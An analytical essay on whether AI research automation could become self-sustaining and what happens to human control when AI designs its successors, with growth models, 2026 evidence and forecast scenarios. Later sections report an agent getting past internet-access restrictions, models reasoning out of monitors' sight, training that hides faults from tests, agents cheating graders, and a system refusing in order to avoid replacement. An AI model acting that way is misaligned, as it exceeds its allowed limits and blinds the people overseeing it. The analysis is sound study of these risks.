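Imagine that a laboratory stops hiring people and buying chips, and leaves its AI to improve algorithmic efficiency. The first doubling takes eight months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the second takes 5.6 months and the third 3.9. The intervals shrink so fast that even an endless series of them fits into a limited time:

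1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after 3.3 times the first doubling time, or about 27 months. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, progress continues but keeps slowing.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 2 years 2 months |
| As long as the last | 6 years 8 months |
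| 1.2 times as long as the last | 17 years |

The pattern in the first row, which Genewein and colleagues call hyperbolic growth, can't actually reach infinity. They expect frictions to turn it into an S-curve long before the end of the series. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve. A great deal could still happen before growth slows.

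Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs, from an intelligence explosion, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Acceleration can sustain itself without leading to an explosion. For example, if the second doubling of capability takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter, each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time still grows without limit, so capability stays finite at any given time.

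### The strength of a feedback loop

Economists describe such loops with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. When the model is applied to AI, how much researchers improve efficiency each month depends on how many researchers there are and how much efficiency they have already achieved. Past discoveries can speed up new ones by providing better tools, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas.

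Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the monthly improvement by 0.6%, an elasticity of 0.6. The improvement then grows more slowly than efficiency itself, so the growth rate falls. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above one. If the elasticity stays constant at E, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last. The ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.5, and the ratio of 1.2 to about 0.74.

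In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, and steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same if they leave out other feedback.

AI provides other feedback. More efficient algorithms give more capable models, and more capable models help find the next algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along the way, and it adds to the direct effect in Jones's model. Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

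a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further improvements, b is the effect of efficiency on capability, and c is the effect of capability on further improvements. With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If better models became more useful for research and c rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling would take 7% less time.

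### Why full automation is not enough

This condition doesn't require AI to do all the research, and a laboratory where AI does all of it may still not meet the condition. Suppose AI replaces every researcher, and each doubling of efficiency lets the laboratory get twice as much research out of the same chips. If the next doubling requires 2.5 times as much research as the last one, it takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows down. If it requires only 1.5 times as much research, it takes three quarters as long, and progress accelerates.

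These figures put numbers on the objection to Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines must set off an explosion.

Automation does make the loop stronger, though. A better model adds little to research on the next one while people do nearly all the thinking, but once AI does the thinking, each improvement directly improves the research. Full automation would also remove human attention as a bottleneck, which is a good reason to expect c to jump when it happens.

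The loop can be strong before that point. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, counts how much of a potential gain survives testing and reaches the next model. If people evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently, most of the gain may survive. A fully autonomous system can do worse if much of its output fails evaluation.

### What the numbers suggest

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues group people, AI labour and experimental compute together as research effort. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Since it took three times the effort to triple efficiency, the loop can sustain itself only if tripling efficiency improves AI enough to triple research effort without outside help.

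Epoch AI's data link efficiency to capability. Tripling the effective compute behind a model raises its ECI score by about 7 points. For those 7 points to triple research effort, each point has to increase that effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

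The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller than 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made research about 9.4 times as productive. This comparison is rough because the fourfold gain was reported for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

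Even 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity gain, and workers' productivity is only one part of research effort. If labour counts for half of research effort and experimental compute for the other half, a fourfold gain in labour productivity only doubles it, which is about 4% per point.

A survey of technical workers by METR (2026) suggests an even lower figure. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The ECI rose by roughly 16 points over that year, so the estimated multiplier grew by just under 3% per point, a fifth of what the condition requires.

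The paper also estimates the same quantity from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much 1% more of their work would add to research effort. Older estimates imply that a model one ECI point better is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. Multiplying this by the AI share of spending gives the gain in research effort per point. For that gain to reach 15%, AI labour would have to account for between half and all of the research budget. Even a fully automated laboratory could fall short of 15% if it spent more than half of its budget on experiments.

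The threshold is no firmer than the estimates below it, because it depends on how fast efficiency and research effort have really grown:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain required per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |

Published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues, who counted only pretraining, estimated 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. The highest estimate, which covers all stages of training, is 10-fold a year. If growth is 10-fold, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would have the opposite effect, because companies would be putting in more work for the same progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its research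 compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year.

In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

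Each point of capability also seems to add more to researchers' productivity than it used to. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff reported being about 4 times as productive in March 2026 and about 12 times as productive in October. If models gained nine points in those seven months, in line with the ECI's recent pace, the threefold rise works out at 12% or 13% a point. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's own models gained more than that, which would make the return lower. METR also regards the October polls as very weak evidence. They are consistent with a return that is rising towards the threshold, but they can't show that it has reached it.

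### The argument about compute

The best-known case for self-sustaining acceleration is Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. In their scenario, AI systems handle the whole cycle of AI development, from framing a research question to testing the finished model. These systems quickly develop better ones, which do the same. Eth and Davidson argue that AI could become dramatically more capable through better software on existing chips. It therefore might not need better chips, which sceptics often say it could not build fast enough.

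This is a good answer to the objection about chip factories. A harder objection is that discovering better software also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Much depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Suppose labour and experimental compute are equally important at first, and AI then supplies 100 times as much labour while compute stays fixed. The table shows the result for three values of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

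| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | About 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 (good substitutes) | About 30-fold |

In the first case, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and the loop would soon weaken. In the last case, AI researchers could largely make up for the shortage by planning better experiments and abandoning bad ones early.

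Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research. When labour becomes cheaper relative to compute, a company will use much more of it if the two are good substitutes, and only a little more if they are not. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, report that the results were inconclusive. The data were poor, and nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If tests on small models reveal enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, so the same chips can run more tests. If only tests near full size are informative, the number those chips can run stays fixed, however many AI researchers there are.

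Better algorithms may also need more compute to show their value. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing further, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms.

Past algorithms tend to work best at large scale, but this may be because companies were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large training runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. An AI set to improve itself on fixed compute might do the same. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it with a frontier laboratory's resources.

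METR did not find a major bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company kept buying more compute. Eth and Davidson's scenario needs progress to keep accelerating on the chips already installed, so METR's result doesn't settle whether that could happen.

### Growth spurts

AI progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. AI is likely to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts".

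If two necessary processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only the first, making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient. Making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the run. Amdahl's law sets this limit, as it does for a company. Progress looks explosive while AI improves the first process, then slows unless AI also learns to improve the second.

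Some processes also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of the chip's maximum speed, neither a person nor an AI can make it more than twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. AI will probably help most where a computer can quickly check the result, as with faster code for running a model. A new architecture is much harder to check, because its benefits may appear only after an expensive training run.

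METR's test with budgets of up to $10,000 looks like a small growth spurt. Agents quickly found easy improvements to a training program, then ran out of ideas. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, where the low branches are soon bare and further searching brings in very little. The Decoder points out that the test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which had come out since, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. Newer agents may therefore keep finding improvements for longer than the test suggests.

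Data could also end a spurt. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. A company can gain only once from filtering internet text better, but the tasks and feedback that models learn from later in training are easier to expand, and AI could help design them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an opposing view, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data is unlikely to become the bottleneck.

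People can be a bottleneck too. If AI lacks research taste, the same few people have to choose what all the automated researchers work on, so each additional one contributes less. The feedback loop then weakens even as the models improve.

Burtsev treats a limited run of acceleration as normal within one research paradigm. As the remaining ideas become harder to exploit, even a strong feedback loop eventually drops below the threshold. A major new architecture could supply new ideas and push the loop above the threshold again. One run of acceleration might even lead to the next, if AI speeds up the search for a new architecture before the old one is exhausted.

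### Better at AI research, but not at everything else

The core loop requires AI to improve only at finding better algorithms, not at tasks like running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to find better algorithms narrow capability, and the abilities that matter to the wider economy broad capability. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability kept growing at its old rate or even more slowly.

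In practice, the division would be less clean, because a model trained to optimise algorithms would probably also be good at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Researchers might solve famous mathematical problems and use computational chemistry to find new materials, while AI barely improved at messier jobs for lack of suitable training data. METR's evidence of faster progress comes from well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether broad capability is accelerating too.

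Narrow progress might also lead to more general capabilities. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help with work that has little training data today. But if such breakthroughs need vision or taste that AI lacks, the loop could keep producing better optimisers without producing a more generally capable system.

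### Revenue that buys more compute

The condition so far assumes that compute is fixed, but AI companies spend their revenue on chips. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to train even more capable ones. This loop can accelerate without any AI doing research. If doubling its training compute more than doubles a company's revenue, the company can afford to more than double its compute the next time. Customers' use of AI also generates data, which can help improve later models in a similar loop.

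The economic loop, in which AI brings in money for more chips, can also help the loop in which AI improves algorithms. Extra chips ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, so the two loops together might pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even if neither would alone. The economic loop is slower, though, because a company has to win customers, raise money and wait for a data centre, whereas better code can be in use the same day.

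By Todd's count, which excludes Google's Gemini, revenue at frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration, which resembles what the loop would produce, comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up. By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year.

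AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue, so investors' expectations can drive the loop for some time, and the loop can stall if those expectations fall. In the longer run, the size of the economy limits spending on AI, so it can keep growing rapidly only if AI makes the economy grow much faster too. Local opposition also causes delays that money can't always remove, and it led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

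### Why doubled progress does not prove a runaway

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This does not prove that the loop has passed the threshold, because the threshold concerns what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and Anthropic's inputs kept growing.

Suppose hiring and new chips produce one unit of progress a month. That progress makes AI useful enough to add half a unit, the half unit adds a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. A loop at half the critical strength therefore doubles the pace for as long as the outside inputs keep growing as before. If they stop growing, progress gradually slows to a stop.

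In general, a loop at a fraction s of the critical strength eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s):

| Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone made progress 1.6 times as fast, which a loop at less than 40% of the critical strength could do. The 9% return, against a threshold of 15%, would put the loop at 60% of the critical strength. Both figures are compatible with a loop that greatly speeds up research but still depends on people and new chips. They do not rule out a stronger loop, because the pace takes time to build up and a runaway would also pass through a doubling before it got faster.

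Cotra emphasizes how long the faster pace has lasted, because a one-time boost fades as researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. In a simple version of Jones's model, where research effort triples every year, a sudden extra doubling of effort makes progress twice as fast at first, but only 1.4 times as fast as before after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Since hiring has not sped up, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace at double. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about 10 times as fast, as if they had ten days for every calendar day.

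If AI is the main reason that progress has stayed fast, its contribution must have kept rising. Some of that rise may come from a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, and some from staff learning to use agents or companies giving agents a larger share of their compute. The gains from staff learning and compute share can run out. For example, the share of research compute that goes to coding agents can grow 100-fold again only if it is still below 1%. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound that much, most of the growth in AI's contribution would have to keep coming from better models.

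Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. His measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of people each patient infects. When it is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development. A loop just above that threshold can look like ordinary progress, just as an epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.05 can be hard to notice for weeks. Progress can also be rapid without a loop, as with the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

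The time it takes to develop a new model also limits the speed. If each improvement leads to another that is 1.5 times as large in the next model, improvements grow about fivefold a year when a model takes three months to develop, but only 1.5-fold when it takes a year. Adding researchers or chips raises this limit only if it shortens development.

The loop might also run through several companies. Suppose one unit of progress at a laboratory leads to 0.6 units in its own next model and 0.5 units at a rival that copies the idea or hires the people who had it. If the rival's progress spreads in the same way, each laboratory is below one by itself but the two together are at 1.1, which even a thorough assessment of one company can't detect.

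### Data that could show the condition is met

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish without revealing their methods. The most useful would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself depends heavily on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, but there is almost no public data on that spending.

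A company could measure the gain from a better model directly by running a randomised trial, in which some researchers get the new model, the others keep the old one, and the company compares what the two groups achieve. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would need to detect a 15% difference, which is easy to miss because researchers' output varies so much. If they were five points apart, the threshold would compound to a doubling, so a much smaller trial would be enough. The trial would still miss any bottleneck that appears only when the whole company speeds up and everyone needs the same chips.

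To test the argument about compute, a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, though AI could replace some of the people. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expect little from either alone and a lot from both, labour and compute are poor substitutes, and a large number of AI researchers would soon lack the compute to run their experiments.

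A chip shortage would be a harder test. If a company's compute and staff stopped growing for a year and its models still improved faster each quarter, that would be strong evidence that the acceleration was sustaining itself.

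## What happens to human control when AI designs its successors?

The difference between automation directed by people and AI that builds its successors is who makes the decisions, not how fast progress is. AI progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still chose every research direction, and it could be slow in a laboratory where they chose none. Who makes the decisions is harder to observe than speed, because a company can keep a person's name on every decision long after that person has stopped affecting the outcome.

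### When direction becomes nominal

Suppose a research manager reviews 400 proposed experiments in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, enough to read a summary but not to check the reasoning behind it. If she approves them all, the record doesn't show whether the proposals were excellent or she had stopped reading. Her company could find out by including some proposals with known flaws. She is still directing the work if she rejects nine in ten of those, but not if she rejects none.

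Figures on AI-written code don't measure how much control people keep. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. The approval identifies who is responsible for the code, but not how closely anyone read it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the additional code entered the codebase without a human comment.

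People can lose some control even when they take their time. If an AI system draws up three research plans and a manager picks one, the system has still decided what she could choose from, and it may have dropped a fourth plan she would have preferred. If another model then evaluates the results, she learns how the plan turned out only through that model. Anthropic already uses Claude to judge coding sessions and research decisions, though people designed those tests.

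AI can also shape a successor without anyone delegating a decision to it. Genewein and colleagues count AI creating or selecting training data for the next generation as a form of recursive improvement, and they think this is plausibly happening already. People may approve a new model's architecture, budget and release date while an earlier model writes much of the training data.

A reasonable test of human control is whether people understand a proposal well enough to reject it, and whether rejecting it changes what the laboratory does next. A laboratory could start failing this test without announcing it, or even without its managers noticing.

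### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, draws a related distinction between weak and strong recursion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even people don't do it, because each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

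Ball thinks even weak recursion could make AI advance faster over the coming year than ever before, and raise the dangers in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. He sees METR's assessment of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks, guided by objectives that managers and executives set.

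This is a fair reading of the 2026 evidence, since Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions had played only a minor part. But the distinction doesn't account for cases where people direct the work only in name. A laboratory where the manager approves 400 experiments a day without reading them would look like weak recursion on an organisation chart. Ball's own standard for safety is stricter. He wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact" and supports laws to enforce this. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would hurt his employer, OpenAI, though he writes that the views are his own.

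### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic similarly says in its share-sale filing that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. According to UA.News, the company is considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of the process.

The statement is about what would be safe and isn't a promise never to try. Much also depends on what counts as meaningful oversight. Thezvi reads the October version of the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. A company that believes this has a strong reason to accept the least oversight it can still call meaningful.

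A few people would have formal authority over such a decision. Under Anthropic's amended prospectus, *S-1/A-1*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders, through their own company, hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it serves good governance more than AI safety. The trustees and founders would also depend on information from inside the laboratory, where AI would be writing more and more of the reports.

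### Three ways it could turn out

In the best outcome Favaro and Clark describe, AI systems find solutions to alignment that people have not found. The systems would need research taste and would already have to be aligned well enough to work honestly on the problem. Developers would therefore have to trust the systems to do the work that is supposed to justify trusting them.

People may be able to check an AI's design for its successor even if they could not have produced it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she would never have discovered. But no comparable check exists for a model's aims. A training method that seems to remove a bad tendency may only have taught the model not to show it in tests.

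The systems might instead recognise that they cannot build a safe successor and stop. They would have to stop even if their developers wanted them to continue, and the developers would find it hard to tell a refusal on good grounds from one by a system trying to avoid its own replacement. The developers could also train the refusal away, and a rival's system might carry on.

In the worst outcome, the rare faults in today's models compound as the models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Favaro and Clark add that developers may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which outcome they are heading toward.

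Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, told the Guardian that he is optimistic about aligning AI up to human-level intelligence but worried about what follows, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. He thinks that once an AI system trains its own successor, existing guardrails may not be enough, and people may not even know in which direction the process is heading.

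### How small faults add up

Suppose each generation keeps the intended aims with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n generations keep them is pⁿ. For twenty generations, this is about 0.82 if p is 0.99, but about 0.36 if p is 0.95. Nobody has measured p for a real model, and aims may drift gradually instead of failing all at once. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that a small difference in p, which a developer could easily miss, has a large effect over many generations.

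Checks improve the odds. If a fault arises with probability f in each generation, and people or tools find and repair a share c of the faults before the model builds its successor, the chance for n generations becomes:

(1 − f(1 − c))ⁿ

| Chance of a fault in each generation | No checks | Checks repair half | Checks repair 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 90% |

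Good checks can therefore make up for quite unreliable training, as long as they stay good. But they may get worse, because each successor is more capable than the last and may be harder to examine. If the share of faults that checks repair falls evenly from 90% in the first generation to zero in the twentieth, the 90% figure in the bottom row drops to 57%. A faulty model may also help build its successor's checks, so that one fault leads to another.

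The outcomes that Favaro and Clark describe correspond to fault rates that change from one generation to the next. In this example, the rate starts at 1% and faults are never repaired. If AI gets better at alignment and the rate falls by a fifth with each generation, the chance of getting through twenty generations without a fault is about 95%. If the rate rises by a fifth each time, the chance is about 13%.

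After five generations, though, the chance of having seen no fault is 97% in the first case and 93% in the second. A developer with five good models in a row would have learned very little about which case applied, which is why the worry about tools for telling them apart is serious.

The formula also assumes that faults are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 5% risk is entirely the risk that the training method is unsound. An unsound method would fail in the first generation, while a sound one would preserve the intended aims in every generation. The chance that those aims last twenty generations is then 95% instead of 36%. A run of good models would also be evidence that the method works, unless its flaw appears only above a certain level of capability.

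Checks are weaker when the reviewers' mistakes are correlated. If three reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three will miss one in ten, and adding more copies doesn't help. This is a realistic problem because, as Salvaggio points out, groups of agents today usually consist of many instances with the same training.

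### What the evidence from 2026 adds

In Anthropic's safety experiment, Claude agents outscored two human researchers on the problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The problem is central to this scenario because people overseeing a superhuman successor would be in the weaker model's position. The result is encouraging, but the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a successor that surpasses people.

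In a test from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. This is more direct evidence for the optimistic outcome, because these are the kind of fault that could pass from one generation to the next. But whoever chose the failures already knew about them, so the test provides evidence about repair and hardly any about detection. In the formula, a fault counts as repaired only if somebody finds it first. Mitigating a failure can also mean making it rarer or milder without removing it.

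One of the main ways to detect a fault in a model is to read its written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they act, and a person or another model can search this text for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only as long as the important reasoning appears in the text and others can follow it. OpenAI has reported that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

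The experiment on GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning supports the same conclusion. If the model can do tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, and do them without writing anything down, it could in principle plan something equally complex without leaving a trace. People can still decide to build models that reason in readable text, even if this makes them less efficient. An AI system that designs its own successor might make the opposite choice just to save compute.

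Some agents also exceeded their authority in 2026. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after one agent got past restrictions on its internet access. These incidents are good evidence that an agent pursuing a task may ignore limits that people set. They are much weaker evidence that today's models have lasting aims of their own, or that such aims would pass to a successor. It is a good sign that OpenAI noticed the breach and acted on it, but other breaches may have gone unnoticed.

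Ball makes the strongest practical argument for optimism. He writes that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI to watch agents for misconduct, strengthen cybersecurity and study how models work inside. Without AI, he thinks safety work would become far harder and perhaps impossible. This is a good reason to let AI do alignment research, but a weaker reason to expect that research to keep up with advances in capabilities, because, as Ball acknowledges, the same work can also make models more capable.

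### Is there a self that improves?

Some critics think the discussion of lost control starts from a false premise. Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the June essay a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes a similar gap between agents that respond to engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole project. It quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who sees shortages of data and compute as obstacles.

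These objections are right about the present, and Favaro and Clark also say that AI cannot yet build its successors. The disagreement is over whether the present trend leads to AI that can. Marketing has made this question harder to discuss. In March, for example, the Chinese developer MiniMax advertised a model as "self-evolving".

Salvaggio goes further and doubts that there is a self to improve. Something has to produce the signal that separates better answers from worse ones, and change that signal when it stops being useful. He argues that a model cannot yet produce equally good signals for every part of its own development. He compares a closed loop, which gets no new information from outside, to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The agents in such a loop would converge on the same tasks and produce noise.

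If he is right, a laboratory that removed its people would decline rather than advance beyond human control, and companies would have a commercial reason to keep people involved. The Princeton experiments partly support him, because the agents persisted with approaches that had failed. But his description of the agents is too harsh, since the expert reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were good.

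The comparison with a microphone also leaves out experiments. A system that trains a small model and measures how well it predicts unfamiliar text gets new information from the result, whether or not a person is watching. Experiments don't give the system good judgement, but with them the loop is not closed in the way his comparison requires.

Human control also doesn't depend on whether the system has a self. Suppose people write a scoring rule, leave AI to improve its scores for twenty generations, and never check whether the rule still measures what they care about. The laboratory could end up with systems that score extremely well but do something nobody wanted, even though people set the direction and no model formed an aim of its own.

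### What people would still do

How much control people gain from verifying AI's work depends on whether the laboratory waits for the results. If it takes two weeks to build a successor and six weeks to examine it properly, a laboratory that waits needs eight weeks per generation and advances at a quarter of its possible speed. If it doesn't wait, three newer models will exist by the time the examiners finish their report on one. Anthropic warns in a filing that model development could outrun its ability to develop, test and introduce safeguards, according to UA.News. The company also admits in the filing that it has not always noticed an acceleration promptly.

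People would also still pay for the chips. Ball describes weak recursion as limited by the capital that a technology's builders can raise, and a laboratory whose AI chose its own research would face the same limit. Its owners could stop the work by cutting off the money or the electricity. This would give them powerful control in an emergency, but only if somebody recognised the emergency in time. It would also let them limit how much research takes place, but not choose the successor's aims.

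People could keep control of the laboratory and still lose influence elsewhere. Favaro and Clark think a self-improving model could dominate the economy as it becomes more capable than people, and they find it hard to predict what an economy would look like once human labour is no longer competitive. Kaplan asks whether such systems would remain harmless and aligned with human interests, and whether people would keep control over their own lives.

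Much outside the laboratory would continue at its old speed. Favaro and Clark expect robotics to follow soon after self-improving AI. Robots could build through the night, but they would still have to wait for permits, for neighbours' objections to be dealt with and for concrete to harden. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligent system would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

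Clinical trials need people as well as time. If AI proposed a thousand promising drugs and each needed a trial with a thousand patients, doctors would have to find a million volunteers. Clark told Axios that today's institutions can handle very few new drug candidates, and asked how to expand their capacity before AI produces many more. Governments can add some capacity by funding more trial centres and training more staff, but this also takes years.

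Elections are slow because constitutions fix their dates, so that those in power cannot choose a convenient moment, and because voters need time to learn how a policy has worked. If a laboratory built one successor a month, it would go through 48 generations of AI between two American presidential elections. Voters who disliked how their government supervised AI might have to wait through dozens of generations before they could replace that government.

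## How likely do forecasters think each scenario is?

Favaro and Clark ranked their scenarios without giving probabilities. Other groups have published their own scenarios, some with numbers or dates, but they divide up the possible futures differently.

### Other sets of scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possibilities in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but it needs a lot of help. If progress slows, it can also do well-defined tasks that take people days. If progress continues, it can do many professional tasks that take people a month, within bounds people set. If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive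 work and can revise its own strategic goals.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress.

The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and its lower projections are already out of date. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, though only at a 50% success rate. A stall that began now would therefore leave AI's software abilities at about the level the paper expects in 2030 if progress slows.

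The British government's set of scenarios is in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the 2023 version, the office chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to choose five of these. The June 2026 update uses the same method, with a sixth uncertainty and new evidence.

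The office did not assess how likely its five scenarios are. Two assume slower progress, two assume continued progress, and one assumes a take-off. None is a true stall, because the office expects capability to keep rising in every case. The two with continued progress differ in whether people stay "in the loop", but this refers to work across the economy, not to AI research. The office also assumed that the British government would not intervene, so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies.

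The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the five scenarios in *The future of AI* mainly around whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether a single developer dominates. The first question comes close to Favaro and Clark's, but the categories still don't match, because CFG's "Plateau" scenario does not always end in a plateau. In that scenario, companies run out of good data, agents learn to cheat the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. A leading company then takes a risk on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the gains are modest and AI shares crash. In the other, the run succeeds and rivals soon have equally capable agents.

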